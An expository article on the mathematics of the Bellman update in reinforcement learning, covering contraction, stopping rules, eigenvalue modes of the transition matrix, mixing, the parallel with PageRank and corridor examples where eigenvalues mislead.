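# The Bellman Update as a Linear Dynamical System: Eigenvalues, Contraction and Convergence Rates in Reinforcement Learning

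## What is a Bellman update, and why does repeating it converge?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act well. Many of its algorithms keep estimates of how much reward is likely to follow from each situation, and improve them with the Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The update replaces the estimate for a situation with the reward expected right away plus a discounted average of the current estimates for the situations that may come next.

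Each new estimate therefore depends on other estimates, which may be just as wrong. Repeating the update still converges to the correct values if the agent acts in a fixed way and the probabilities are known. The errors then form a linear dynamical system, because every update multiplies the vector of errors by the same matrix. That matrix shrinks the errors, and how fast it shrinks them determines how long the computation takes.

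### States, policies and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state at random. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the route by which the agent arrived makes no difference. Van Roy (2025), in *Value Iteration*, gives the example of a queue with room for twenty waiting customers. The state is the number waiting and the action is the speed of service. Fast service costs 30 per step and finishes with a customer with probability 0.7, while slow service is free and does so with probability 0.4. Each waiting customer costs 1 per step, and a customer who finds the queue full leaves, at a cost of 500. (Costs are negative rewards.)

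A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For this queue, the best policy at a discount factor of 0.99 is to serve slowly when up to 12 customers are waiting and fast when more are. Once we fix a policy, the transition probabilities and expected rewards depend only on the current state, so we can write them as a transition matrix P and a vector r. The entry of P in row s, column s' is the probability of moving from state s to state s', so each row sums to 1. The vector r lists the expected immediate reward in each state.

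The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on. If no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). People often call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

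With n states, a value function is just a list of n numbers, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, builds his account of the theory on this observation. Questions about algorithms become questions about vectors and matrices. Write v for the vector of true values. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so

v = r + γPv.

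This is a set of n linear equations in n unknowns. Collecting terms gives (I − γP)v = r, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

v = (I − γP)⁻¹r.

*Discounted MDP* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) shows that the inverse always exists for γ below 1, because no eigenvalue of P exceeds 1 in absolute value. The reason he gives for iterating instead is that inverting the matrix takes on the order of n³ operations, while a single Bellman update takes about n². A second reason matters more for learning. An agent that does not know P cannot invert the matrix, but it can still imitate the update using observed transitions.

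### The update and its error

For a fixed policy, the Bellman update of an estimate V is

V ← r + γPV.

T(V) denotes the right-hand side. T is affine, meaning it multiplies V by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector. The vector of true values is the only one that T leaves unchanged.

In a two-state example, the agent stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.1. From state 2 it moves to state 1 with probability 0.2 and stays with probability 0.8. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 2 gives none. So P has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), and r = (1, 0). With γ = 0.9, solving the two equations gives v ≈ (7.568, 4.865). State 2 has a fairly high value although it gives no reward, because the agent soon leaves it for state 1.

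Now start from V₀ = (0, 0) and update. The first update simply returns the rewards, V₁ = (1, 0). The second gives

- state 1: 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 1.81
- state 2: 0 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.18

so V₂ = (1.81, 0.18). These numbers have a direct meaning. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out, k updates from zero produce the expected discounted reward over the first k steps. V₂ is exactly right for an agent that stops after two steps, and it is far too low for one that carries on.

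The behaviour of the error is simpler than that of the estimates. Let e = V − v be the error vector. Subtracting v = r + γPv from the update cancels r, and what remains is

e ← γPe.

After k updates the error is eₖ = γᵏPᵏe₀, which does not contain the rewards. The rewards affect the values the estimates converge to, and so the size of the initial error for a given starting guess, but they do not affect how that error changes from one update to the next.

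Cesa-Bianchi interprets this formula using the entries of Pᵏ, which are the probabilities of getting from one state to another in k steps. The error at a state after k updates is γᵏ times the initial error averaged over the states the agent might be in k steps later, weighted by these probabilities. Discounting shrinks the error, and averaging mixes it between states. In the example, the error starts at (−7.568, −4.865) and becomes (−6.568, −4.865) after one update and (−5.758, −4.685) after two.

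Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes both its direction and its length. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the factor is called its eigenvalue. The vector (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector of every transition matrix P, with eigenvalue 1, because P averages the entries of a vector and the average of equal numbers is the same number. In the example, (1, 0) is not an eigenvector, since P turns it into (0.9, 0.2). If an error splits into eigenvectors, each piece shrinks at its own rate, which depends on its eigenvalue.

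A norm measures a vector's size as a single number. The maximum norm, ‖x‖∞, is the largest absolute value among the vector's entries, so for an error vector it is the largest error in any state. The Euclidean norm is the vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, the initial error has a maximum norm of 7.568 and a Euclidean norm of about 9.0.

Whether an update shrinks an error can depend on the norm, so any claim that it does is incomplete without one. In a different chain, where every state leads to state 2, one update at γ = 0.9 turns the error (0, 1) into (0.9, 0.9). The maximum norm falls from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean norm rises from 1 to about 1.27. Rawat uses the same chain to make a related point about solving for the values directly: an error in the rewards can grow by a factor of up to 10 in the maximum norm and up to 13.47 in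 the Euclidean norm.

### Why the error must shrink

A map is a contraction in a given norm if it multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor below 1. The Bellman update is a contraction in the maximum norm with factor γ, and the proof for a fixed policy is short.

Take any two vectors U and W. The rewards cancel in the difference, so T(U) − T(W) = γP(U − W). The entry of P(U − W) for state s is a weighted average of the entries of U − W, with row s of P as the weights. These weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and an average cannot be larger in absolute value than the largest thing in it. Therefore

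‖T(U) − T(W)‖∞ ≤ γ‖U − W‖∞.

The update leaves v unchanged, so setting W = v shows that each update reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. After k updates, the largest error is at most γᵏ times its initial size.

In the two-state example, the first three updates multiply the largest error by 0.868, 0.877 and 0.883, each slightly below the theorem's bound of 0.9. The error in state 2 does not change in the first update, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem bounds only the largest error. An individual error can even grow, as when an initial error of (1, 0) becomes (0.81, 0.18) and state 2, whose estimate was exact, picks up an error of 0.18 from state 1.

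The same factor holds when the update also chooses the best action. The Bellman optimality update is

V(s) ← maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a)V(s')],

where the sum runs over next states s'. Repeating it is the algorithm that people call value iteration. This map is no longer affine, because the best action can switch as V changes, and so the error no longer follows one fixed matrix. The proof needs one extra fact, which is that taking a maximum cannot amplify a disagreement. Let f and g be two lists of numbers, one number per action, and let a be an action that attains the maximum of f. Then

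max f − max g ≤ f(a) − g(a) ≤ max |f − g|,

because g(a) is at most max g. Swapping f and g gives the other direction. Rawat illustrates it with f = (3, 5) and g = (4.5, 4): the entries differ by 1.5 and 1, while the two maxima differ by only 0.5.

To apply this, fix a state and let f and g be the bracketed quantities computed from U and from W. For each action, the rewards cancel in f − g, leaving γ times an average of U − W. This is at most γ‖U − W‖∞ in absolute value, so the maxima of f and g differ by at most that much. Rawat ran the optimality update with γ = 0.9 on a small problem in which the agent decides whether to keep or replace an engine. The first four updates multiplied the largest error by 0.813, 0.900, 0.888 and 0.900. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same γᵏ bound for action values, which score a state together with the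 first action taken there.

Grand-Clément proves the contraction differently, making it clearer that the proof needs only two properties of the update. Raising the estimates never lowers any entry of the result, and adding a constant to every estimate adds exactly γ times that constant to every entry of the result. Let c = ‖U − W‖∞. No entry of U exceeds the corresponding entry of W by more than c, so no entry of T(U) exceeds the corresponding entry of T(W) by more than γc. The same holds with U and W swapped. This proof covers both versions of the update.

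Contraction in the maximum norm also means that the states don't all have to be updated together. Van Roy shows that value iteration still converges if each round updates only some of the states, provided that every state keeps being updated. Each update leaves that state's error at no more than γ times the current worst error, so once every state has been updated, the worst error is at most γ times its earlier value.

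### Banach's theorem and the history

The general result is Banach's fixed-point theorem. A contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, meaning a point that the map leaves unchanged. Repeating the map from any starting point approaches the fixed point, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most the contraction factor. "Complete" means that the space has no missing limits. Halving is a contraction on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, but repeated halving approaches 0, which is not in the set, so there is no fixed point. The space of lists of n real numbers is complete.

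The iteration converges because each step is at most γ times as long as the one before, with γ < 1, so the total length of the remaining steps is bounded by the tail of a geometric series, which tends to zero. The limit is a point that the map leaves unchanged. There is only one such point, since two at distance d would satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0.

For a fixed policy, the theorem adds little because linear algebra already gives the solution. It matters more for the optimality update, which can't be solved by inverting a matrix. The theorem establishes that a unique solution exists, and Grand-Clément shows that this solution is the best achievable value from every state at once. An agent attains it by always taking an action that achieves the maximum in the update, and no policy that uses the full history can do better.

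Stefan Banach published his fixed-point theorem in 1922. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) studied games in which two players jointly influence the rewards and the movement between states. A Markov decision process is such a game with only one player, so the paper contained value iteration as a special case, though people recognised this only later. Bellman published his paper on Markovian decision processes in 1957, and Ronald Howard published a book on policy iteration in 1960. Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of a policy exactly and switching to the actions that look best given those values. In 1965, David Blackwell showed that monotonicity and the discounting of constants, the two properties in Grand-Clément's argument, are enough to make a map a contraction.

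Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, credits Eric Denardo's 1967 work with first developing the theory in terms of contractions. He organises the book around monotonicity and contraction, and considers the rest of a problem's structure "largely inconsequential" for the character of the theory. That seems right about whether the iteration converges, but the structure of P can matter a good deal for how fast it converges, because γ is only an upper limit on the factor by which errors shrink.

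### How many updates it takes

The bound converts directly into a number of updates. To be sure of cutting the error by a factor of 100, choose k so that γᵏ ≤ 1/100, or

k ≥ ln 100 / ln(1/γ).

This gives 44 updates for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999. When γ is close to 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1 − γ, so the count is about 4.6/(1 − γ), or 4.6 effective horizons. Each extra nine in the discount factor therefore requires roughly ten times as many updates.

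Rawat measured a related quantity on random chains of fifty states with rewards between 0 and 1. He started from zero and counted the updates needed to bring the largest error below 0.001.

| γ | Effective horizon | Updates that guarantee a 100-fold reduction | Updates Rawat needed for an error below 0.001 | Largest value in those chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 81 | 5.4 |
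| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 1,075 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 13,097 | 492.6 |

His counts rise faster than the effective horizon because his target is an absolute error. The values grow with γ, so starting from zero leaves a larger error to reduce.

Putting the largest values from the table into the formula predicts Rawat's counts almost exactly, so the bound is nearly tight here. This is probably because all states in a well-mixed random chain have nearly the same value, so starting from zero gives nearly the same error in every state.

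The bound is exact when the error is the same in every state. If every entry of e equals c, averaging leaves e unchanged, so the update only multiplies it by γ. In the two-state example, an initial estimate of (8.568, 5.865) is one unit too high in both states. The next estimate, (8.468, 5.765), is 0.9 too high in both, and reducing the error 100-fold takes the full 44 updates. No bound that holds for every starting point can therefore have a factor smaller than γ. Starting from zero takes 43 updates, only one fewer, although the initial error is far from constant.

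These counts also bear on the choice between iterating and solving the equations directly. On the rough operation counts above, k updates cost kn² against n³ for the inverse, so iteration is cheaper only when k is smaller than the number of states. At γ = 0.999 that means several thousand states at least. (Many real transition matrices consist mostly of zeros, which changes the cost of both methods.)

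### Knowing when to stop

The error bound involves the true values, which are what the computation is trying to find. In practice one can observe only how much the estimates changed in the last update. Fortunately the contraction turns this change into a bound on the error. The distance from Vₖ to v is at most the distance from Vₖ to Vₖ₊₁ plus the distance from Vₖ₊₁ to v, and the latter is at most γ times the distance from Vₖ to v. Rearranging gives

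‖Vₖ − v‖∞ ≤ ‖Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ‖∞ / (1 − γ).

Stopping once an update changes no entry by more than ε(1 − γ) guarantees an error of at most ε. The same rule works for the optimality update, with the optimal values in place of v. Grand-Clément also limits the number of updates needed. For the two-state example, starting from zero with ε = 0.01, the limit is 70. V₆₂ is the first estimate to pass the test, and also the first with a true error below 0.01, at 0.0097. The rule adds almost no unnecessary updates here because the remaining error is by then nearly the same in both states.

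The factor 1 − γ is easy to forget, but it matters when γ is high. At γ = 0.999, the estimates can be off by 1 even when an update changes none of them by more than 0.001, so they can look settled when they are still moving slowly.

A policy that acts greedily on estimates that are wrong by up to ε can fall short of the best policy's value by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε at γ = 0.9. *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (Grand-Clément, 2021) gives a matching stopping rule, due to Martin Puterman. If the updates stop when the last change is at most ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), the greedy policy is within ε of the best.

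### Lowering the discount factor

Lowering γ reduces the number of updates needed, but it also changes the values they converge to. In the two-state example, the true values are (1.846, 0.308) at γ = 0.5, (7.568, 4.865) at γ = 0.9 and about (67.75, 64.50) at γ = 0.99. State 1 is therefore worth six times as much as state 2 at γ = 0.5, but only about 5% more at γ = 0.99.

Lowering γ can also change the best policy. Suppose that an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 five steps later. The later reward is worth 2γ⁵, which is 1.18 at γ = 0.9 and 0.06 at γ = 0.5, and the best choice switches at about γ = 0.87. If the correct γ is 0.99 and the computation uses 0.9, the estimates will settle about ten times sooner, but in the two-state example they will be about 60 units too low in both states, and further updates will not correct the error. A lower γ does little harm when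 only the choice of action matters and the ranking of actions stays the same. Whether it does depends on the problem, and checking usually means solving it at the higher γ as well.

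## What do the eigenvalues of the transition matrix say about speed?

The contraction proof gives the same factor, γ, for every problem with that discount factor. The eigenvalues of P give more detail, because each one sets the rate at which a separate part of the error shrinks. The slowest part is usually an error that all states share, which matters least for choosing actions.

### Dividing the error into modes

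Suppose that P is diagonalisable, which means that it has n linearly independent eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. (Without a full set of eigenvectors, extra factors that grow with the number of updates can appear.) Any starting error is then a combination of eigenvectors, e₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ. An update multiplies the error by γP, and P multiplies uᵢ by λᵢ, so after k updates

eₖ = a₁(γλ₁)ᵏu₁ + … + aₙ(γλₙ)ᵏuₙ.

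Each term is a mode. One update multiplies mode i by γλᵢ, whatever the other modes are doing.

If the estimates start from V = 0, the rewards determine how large each mode is. Write the reward vector as r = b₁u₁ + … + bₙuₙ. The true values are the infinite sum r + γPr + γ²P²r + …, and k updates from zero add up the first k terms. The part still missing along uᵢ is therefore a geometric series that starts at bᵢ(γλᵢ)ᵏ, and it sums to

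bᵢ(γλᵢ)ᵏ / (1 − γλᵢ).

*Deflated Dynamics Value Iteration* (Lee, Rakhsha and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula to show why value iteration is slow when γ is close to 1. The numerator determines how fast the mode decays, and the denominator affects its initial size. An eigenvalue near 1 therefore makes the mode both larger at the start and slower to decay. At γ = 0.99, a reward component with λ = 1 produces a value 100 times its own size, because the reward pattern persists from step to step and accumulates. A component with λ = 0.5 soon averages out, so it produces a value only about twice its size.

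### The all-ones mode

The all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1, and no eigenvalue of P is larger in absolute value. If u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and s is the state where its entry is largest in absolute value, then (Pu)(s) = λu(s). The left side is a weighted average of the entries of u, so its absolute value is at most |u(s)|. Therefore |λ| ≤ 1.

The spectral radius of γP is therefore γ. *Convex Programs and Lyapunov Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Hu, 2022) treats the update as what control theorists call a linear time-invariant system, which applies the same matrix at every step. Convergence then follows from γ < 1, with no need to find a suitable norm.

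The full error shrinks like γᵏ in the long run unless the all-ones mode is absent at the start. When the chain (the random movement between states under the fixed policy) has a single stationary distribution μ, the size of this mode is the average of the errors across states, weighted by μ. This distribution is a row of probabilities with μP = μ, and it gives the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state. Modes with eigenvalues λᵢ other than 1 contribute nothing to the average, because μPuᵢ equals both μuᵢ and λᵢμuᵢ, which is possible only if μuᵢ = 0. Since μPe = μe, each update multiplies the average by exactly γ. For estimates that start from zero, the initial size of the all-ones mode is the long-run average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the mode is absent only if rewards average out to zero.

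The number of states doesn't affect this rate. In *Inexact Policy Iteration Methods for Large-Scale Markov Decision Processes*, Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues (2024) ran value iteration at γ = 0.9 on problems with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 states. Reaching an accuracy of 10⁻⁹ took 270, 271 and 273 updates, respectively.

### The two-state example solved

The two-state chain, whose matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), has eigenvalues 1 and 0.7. The eigenvector for 0.7 is (1, −2), which P turns into (0.7, −1.4). The reward vector (1, 0) is two thirds of (1, 1) plus one third of (1, −2). At γ = 0.9, the sizes of the two errors after k updates from zero are

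- along (1, 1): (2/3) × 0.9ᵏ / (1 − 0.9) = 6.667 × 0.9ᵏ
- along (1, −2): (1/3) × 0.63ᵏ / (1 − 0.63) = 0.901 × 0.63ᵏ

After ten updates the estimates are (5.234, 2.558), against true values of (7.568, 4.865). The estimated difference between the states is 2.676, which is within 1% of the true difference of 2.703. The common level is still 35% too low, at 4.342 instead of 6.667.

The two modes also explain why the largest error shrank by factors of 0.868, 0.877 and 0.883 in the first few updates. This error is in state 1, where the two modes have the same sign. The faster-decaying mode pulls the factor below 0.9 at first, and the factor rises towards 0.9 as that mode fades. In state 2 the modes have opposite signs, and their changes cancel exactly in the first update, so the error there did not move. Rawat gives a similar explanation for the uneven factors in his engine problem, where γP for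 the best policy has a second mode that shrinks by a factor of 0.45 per update.

Raising γ to 0.99 increases the common level of the true values from 6.667 to 66.67, but the difference between the states only from 2.70 to 3.26. It also increases the number of updates needed to reduce the error 100-fold, from 44 to 459 for the common level and from 10 to 13 for the difference.

### Why differences matter, and who proved the rate

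An agent choosing between actions needs only the differences between value estimates. If every estimate is 5 too low, every action's score is 5γ too low, and the ranking of the actions is still correct. The natural measure of progress is then the span of the error, its largest entry minus its smallest, which ignores the all-ones mode. For a fixed policy, the span shrinks in the long run at a rate of γ|λ2| per update, where λ2 is the second eigenvalue. In the two-state example, the span shrinks at this rate from the start and is 2.703 × 0.63ᵏ after k updates.

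Morton and Wecker (1977), in *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes*, proved a more general version of this for updates that choose actions. They studied relative values, meaning the value of each state minus the value of a fixed reference state. If the best policy is unique, the error in the relative values shrinks at least as fast as (γλ)ᵏ for every λ above |λ2|, where λ2 comes from that policy's transition matrix. A fixed policy is the special case with one action per state. The theorem also covers discount factors of 1 and above, as long as γ|λ2| is below 1. In the two-state example with γ = 1, the common level of the values grows by 2/3 with every update, while the difference between the states converges to 3.33.

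The result for discounted problems is somewhat older. In *Generic Rank-One Corrections for Value Iteration in Markovian Decision Problems*, Bertsekas (1994) credits a 1971 work with showing that value iteration converges at the second-eigenvalue rate once a correction removes the common error. He adds that value iteration typically finds an optimal policy long before it finds the optimal values, as one would expect if the differences settle first. *On Value Iteration Convergence in Connected MDPs* (Mustafin, Olshevsky and Paschalidis, 2024) refers readers to Martin Puterman's textbook for the faster rate, and Gargiani and colleagues also take the γ|λ2| rate from a textbook.

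People still rediscover the effect. In *Revisiting Value Iteration*, Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) ran value iteration on a nine-state problem and a random ten-state problem, and plotted the span of the error for discount factors γ from 0.8 to 0.999. The span kept falling geometrically, at a rate clearly below 1, even as γ approached 1. Morton and Wecker's theorem predicts this long-run behaviour whenever the best policy is unique and its |λ2| is below 1, so their claim that the existing literature cannot explain these plots seems too strong.

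### Mixing

The second eigenvalue is closely related to how quickly the effect of the agent's starting state fades. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026, appendix) defines a policy's mixing time in the usual way, as the smallest number of steps after which the distribution over states is within 1/4 of the stationary distribution, wherever the agent started. Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of states. In the two-state example, the mixing time is 3 steps.

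If two states lead to nearly the same distribution after k steps, their errors after k updates are nearly equal, because both average the same initial errors with nearly the same weights. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) proves that the distance between Pᵏ and its limit at least halves with every mixing time. The span of the error therefore also halves at least once per mixing time, on top of the discounting. If the mixing time is m, |λ2| is at most 2^(−1/m), so a short mixing time keeps |λ2| well below 1.

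In the extreme case, every row of P is the same, so the next state doesn't depend on the current one and the chain mixes in one step. Every eigenvalue is then 0 except the eigenvalue of 1 for the all-ones vector. After one update, the error is the same in every state, so the differences between state values are exactly right, but at γ = 0.99 the shared error still takes 459 updates to shrink by a factor of 100.

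A random walk on a ring is much slower. Suppose there are 51 states in a circle, and the agent stays put with probability 1/2 and moves to each neighbour with probability 1/4. The eigenvectors are waves around the ring. If the error at position s is cos(θs), the average over its two neighbours is cos(θ)cos(θs), so P multiplies the wave by ½ + ½cos(θ). A whole number of wavelengths has to fit around the ring, so θ is a multiple of 2π/51. The slowest mode after the all-ones mode is a single wave around the whole ring, with λ2 ≈ 0.996. At γ = 0.99 the span therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.986 per update, hardly better than γ alone. The most jagged wave, which nearly alternates in sign from one state to the next, has an eigenvalue below 0.001 and almost disappears after one update. Broad errors last longer than local ones because information has to diffuse around the ring. For large rings 1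 − λ2 is about π²/n², so doubling the number of states makes this gap about four times smaller.

The number of updates needed to reduce a mode 100-fold is as follows.

| Part of the error | Eigenvalue | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences, one-step mixing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Differences, two-state example | 0.7 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Slowest differences, ring of 51 | 0.996 | 43 | 333 | 960 |
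| Common level, any chain | 1 | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |

Mustafin, Olshevsky and Paschalidis attribute the shrinking of the span to two sources, discounting and mixing. Their contributions add on a logarithmic scale, since ln(1/(γ|λ2|)) = ln(1/γ) + ln(1/|λ2|). When both factors are close to 1, the sum is roughly (1 − γ) + (1 − |λ2|). On the ring, discounting accounts for nearly all of the sum at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.999 mixing contributes almost four times as much as discounting. The second eigenvalue is therefore worth knowing mainly when the effective horizon is long compared with the time the chain takes to mix.

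These are long-run rates, and the first few updates can be slower. A single step of averaging multiplies the span by at most the largest total variation distance between any two rows of P, which is 0.7 in the two-state example. This distance is smaller when the rows overlap more. Nussbaum (2003), in *Notes on the Second Eigenvalue of the Google Matrix*, uses a formula of R. L. Dobrushin to get from this kind of comparison to |λ2|. On the ring, two agents starting on opposite sides cannot reach a common state until step 13, so for some starting errors the first 12 updates shrink the span by discounting alone.

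### Periodic chains and complex eigenvalues

A chain that cycles does not mix. If two states always lead to each other, P has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. An error of (1, −1) becomes (−γ, γ), then (γ², −γ²). Its sign changes with every update, and its span shrinks only by a factor of γ. More generally, if an agent can get from every state to every other but can return to a state only in multiples of d steps, P has d eigenvalues of absolute value 1. Gargiani and colleagues point out that |λ2| is then 1, so removing the common error does not improve the convergence rate.

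A chance of staying put breaks the cycle. Staying with probability 1/2 replaces each eigenvalue λ by (1 + λ)/2, which turns −1 into 0. This is why the walk on the ring includes pauses. Without them, it would not be exactly periodic, since 51 is odd, but its second eigenvalue would be about −0.998, and it would even out its errors more slowly than the walk that pauses half the time.

If every state can reach every other and the chain is not periodic, some power of P has only positive entries. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that multiplying by this power strictly reduces the span of any vector that isn't constant. Mustafin, Olshevsky and Paschalidis cite an upper bound of n² − 2n + 2 on the power needed for n states. For 51 states the bound is 2,501, but a power of 25 is enough for the ring.

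Complex eigenvalues appear when the agent tends to circulate in one direction. Suppose three states form a circle, and the agent moves clockwise with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1. Besides 1, the eigenvalues are −0.35 ± 0.78i, with absolute value 0.854. The two complex modes combine into a real pattern of errors that rotates by about 114 degrees per update and shrinks by a factor of 0.854γ. The absolute value of the eigenvalues determines how fast the pattern shrinks, and their angle determines how fast it rotates. As the pattern rotates, the error in a single state can swing from too high to too low and back, so a temporary rise in one state's error does not mean that the iteration is failing.

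### Bottlenecks and closed classes

A bottleneck makes a chain mix slowly even when most of its movement is fast. Suppose the states form two rooms, and the agent crosses from any state to the other room with probability 0.001. An error that is +1 throughout one room and −1 throughout the other is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 − 0.001 − 0.001 = 0.998. If the agent moves quickly within each room, this is the second-largest eigenvalue. At γ = 0.999, reducing this error 100-fold takes 1,534 updates.

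Unlike the all-ones mode, this mode can affect decisions. If one room gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none, the rooms' true values differ by about 334. Updates that start from zero build up this difference slowly, so an agent deciding whether to give up some reward to change rooms would underestimate the benefit for hundreds of updates.

If the crossing probability is zero, each room is a closed class, a set of states that the agent never leaves. The eigenvalue 1 then appears once for each class, because an error can be constant within each class but differ between classes. The common level of each class shrinks at rate γ, and so do the differences between classes.

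Episodes that end are an exception. We can model the end of an episode as a state that the process never leaves and that gives no further reward, so its value is zero. If its estimate starts at zero, it has no error, and errors in the other states depend only on transitions among those states. If every step ends the episode with probability 0.1, each update shrinks the whole error, including the part shared by all states, to at most 0.9γ times its previous size. The iteration then converges even at γ = 1.

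### The parallel with PageRank

The same mathematics governs PageRank, the score that Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page devised for ranking web pages. An imaginary surfer follows a random link with probability c, and otherwise jumps to a page drawn from a fixed distribution u. The scores w are the surfer's long-run visiting frequencies, which satisfy

w = cwP + (1 − c)u.

The probability c is the damping factor. Boldi, Santini and Vigna note in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* that most applications still use 0.85, the value Brin and Page originally suggested, and they call the choice "eminently empirical".

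Each update with this equation multiplies the error by cP, as the Bellman update multiplies it by γP, but the error is now a row vector to the left of the matrix. The current and true scores each sum to 1, so the error's entries sum to zero. The error therefore has no counterpart of the all-ones mode, and it shrinks at rate c|λ2|. If the web contains two or more closed groups of pages, |λ2| is 1 and the rate is c. *Jordan Canonical Form of the Google Matrix* gives this cᵏ decay as the reason PageRank is quick to compute. Reducing the error 100-fold takes 29 updates at c = 0.85 but would take 459 at c = 0.99.

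Avrachenkov, Gregoris and Litvak (2026), in *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation*, turn the parallel into an exact identity. Take a chain in which every state can reach every other, with non-negative rewards that are not all zero. Run the chain backwards in time, set c = γ, and let the surfer restart in each state with probability proportional to μ(s)r(s). The value of state s is then

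v(s) = (average reward / (1 − γ)) × w(s)/μ(s),

where the average reward is the long-run average. Time runs backwards because a value adds up the rewards that lie ahead of a state, while a PageRank score adds up the paths that lead into it. In the two-state example μ = (2/3, 1/3), and the surfer always restarts in state 1, the only state with a reward. The PageRank scores at c = 0.9 are (0.757, 0.243). Dividing them by μ and multiplying by 6.667 gives the true values, 7.568 and 4.865.

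## When do eigenvalues give the wrong picture?

Eigenvalues determine how fast errors shrink in the long run, but they may be of very little use for predicting the errors after the first few updates. Some computations finish before errors start shrinking at the long-run rate.

### A corridor where every eigenvalue is zero

Suppose ten states form a corridor. The agent moves one state forward at every step, and stepping out of the last state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A state d steps from the exit has the value γᵈ⁻¹. At γ = 0.9, the values range from 1 in the last state to 0.387 in the first.

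The terminal state has no error, so we can delete its row and column from P. In the remaining matrix, a row may sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the process ends. Akian, Gaubert and colleagues (2020) work with matrices of this kind in *Multiply Accelerated Value Iteration for Non-Symmetric Affine Fixed Point Problems*. If we order the states from entrance to exit, our matrix has a 1 just to the right of each diagonal entry except the last, and 0 everywhere else. It is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and all ten are 0.

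In a chain that mixes in one step, the eigenvalues other than 1 are also 0, and the differences between state values are correct after one update. In the corridor, by contrast, if all values start at 0, each update corrects only one more state, starting with the one nearest the exit. After k updates, k states are correct and the others are still at 0. The largest error is in the uncorrected state nearest the exit, and it equals γᵏ. The error therefore equals the contraction bound for the first nine updates, and the tenth reduces it from 0.387 to 0.

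Information about the reward moves back one state per update, but the eigenvalues do not depend on how far it has to go. A corridor of 1,000 states also has only zero eigenvalues, yet it takes 1,000 updates to converge.

### Gelfand's formula

The norm of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can multiply the norm of a vector. Gelfand's formula, named after the mathematician Israel Gelfand, connects it to the spectral radius ρ(A). For any square matrix and any norm,

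ρ(A) = lim ‖Aᵏ‖^(1/k) as k → ∞.

The quantity on the right is the average factor per update over k updates, for the worst starting error. As Akian and colleagues point out, the long-run rate of the iteration is the same in every norm. Any two norms on lists of n numbers differ by at most a constant factor, and the kth root of a constant tends to 1 as k grows.

The formula does not limit how long the average takes to settle. Suppose the agent in the corridor now pauses with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise moves forward. All ten eigenvalues of P become 0.5, so the spectral radius of γP at γ = 0.9 is 0.45. If every state starts with an error of 1, the largest error after k updates is at the entrance, where it equals 0.9ᵏ times the probability that an agent starting there is still in the corridor after k steps.

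| Updates | Largest error | 0.45ᵏ | Average factor per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.348 | 0.00034 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.0000001 | 0.861 |
| 30 | 0.0009 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.792 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.598 |

At a rate of 0.45 per update, the error would fall 100-fold in 6 updates. It actually takes 25, and the contraction bound guarantees it within 44. Even after 100 updates, the average factor per update is still well above its limit.

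### Missing eigenvectors

Splitting an error into modes requires n independent eigenvectors, but the original corridor has only one, an error at the entrance alone. That error disappears in one update because no state leads to the entrance. All other errors move along the corridor toward the entrance before disappearing.

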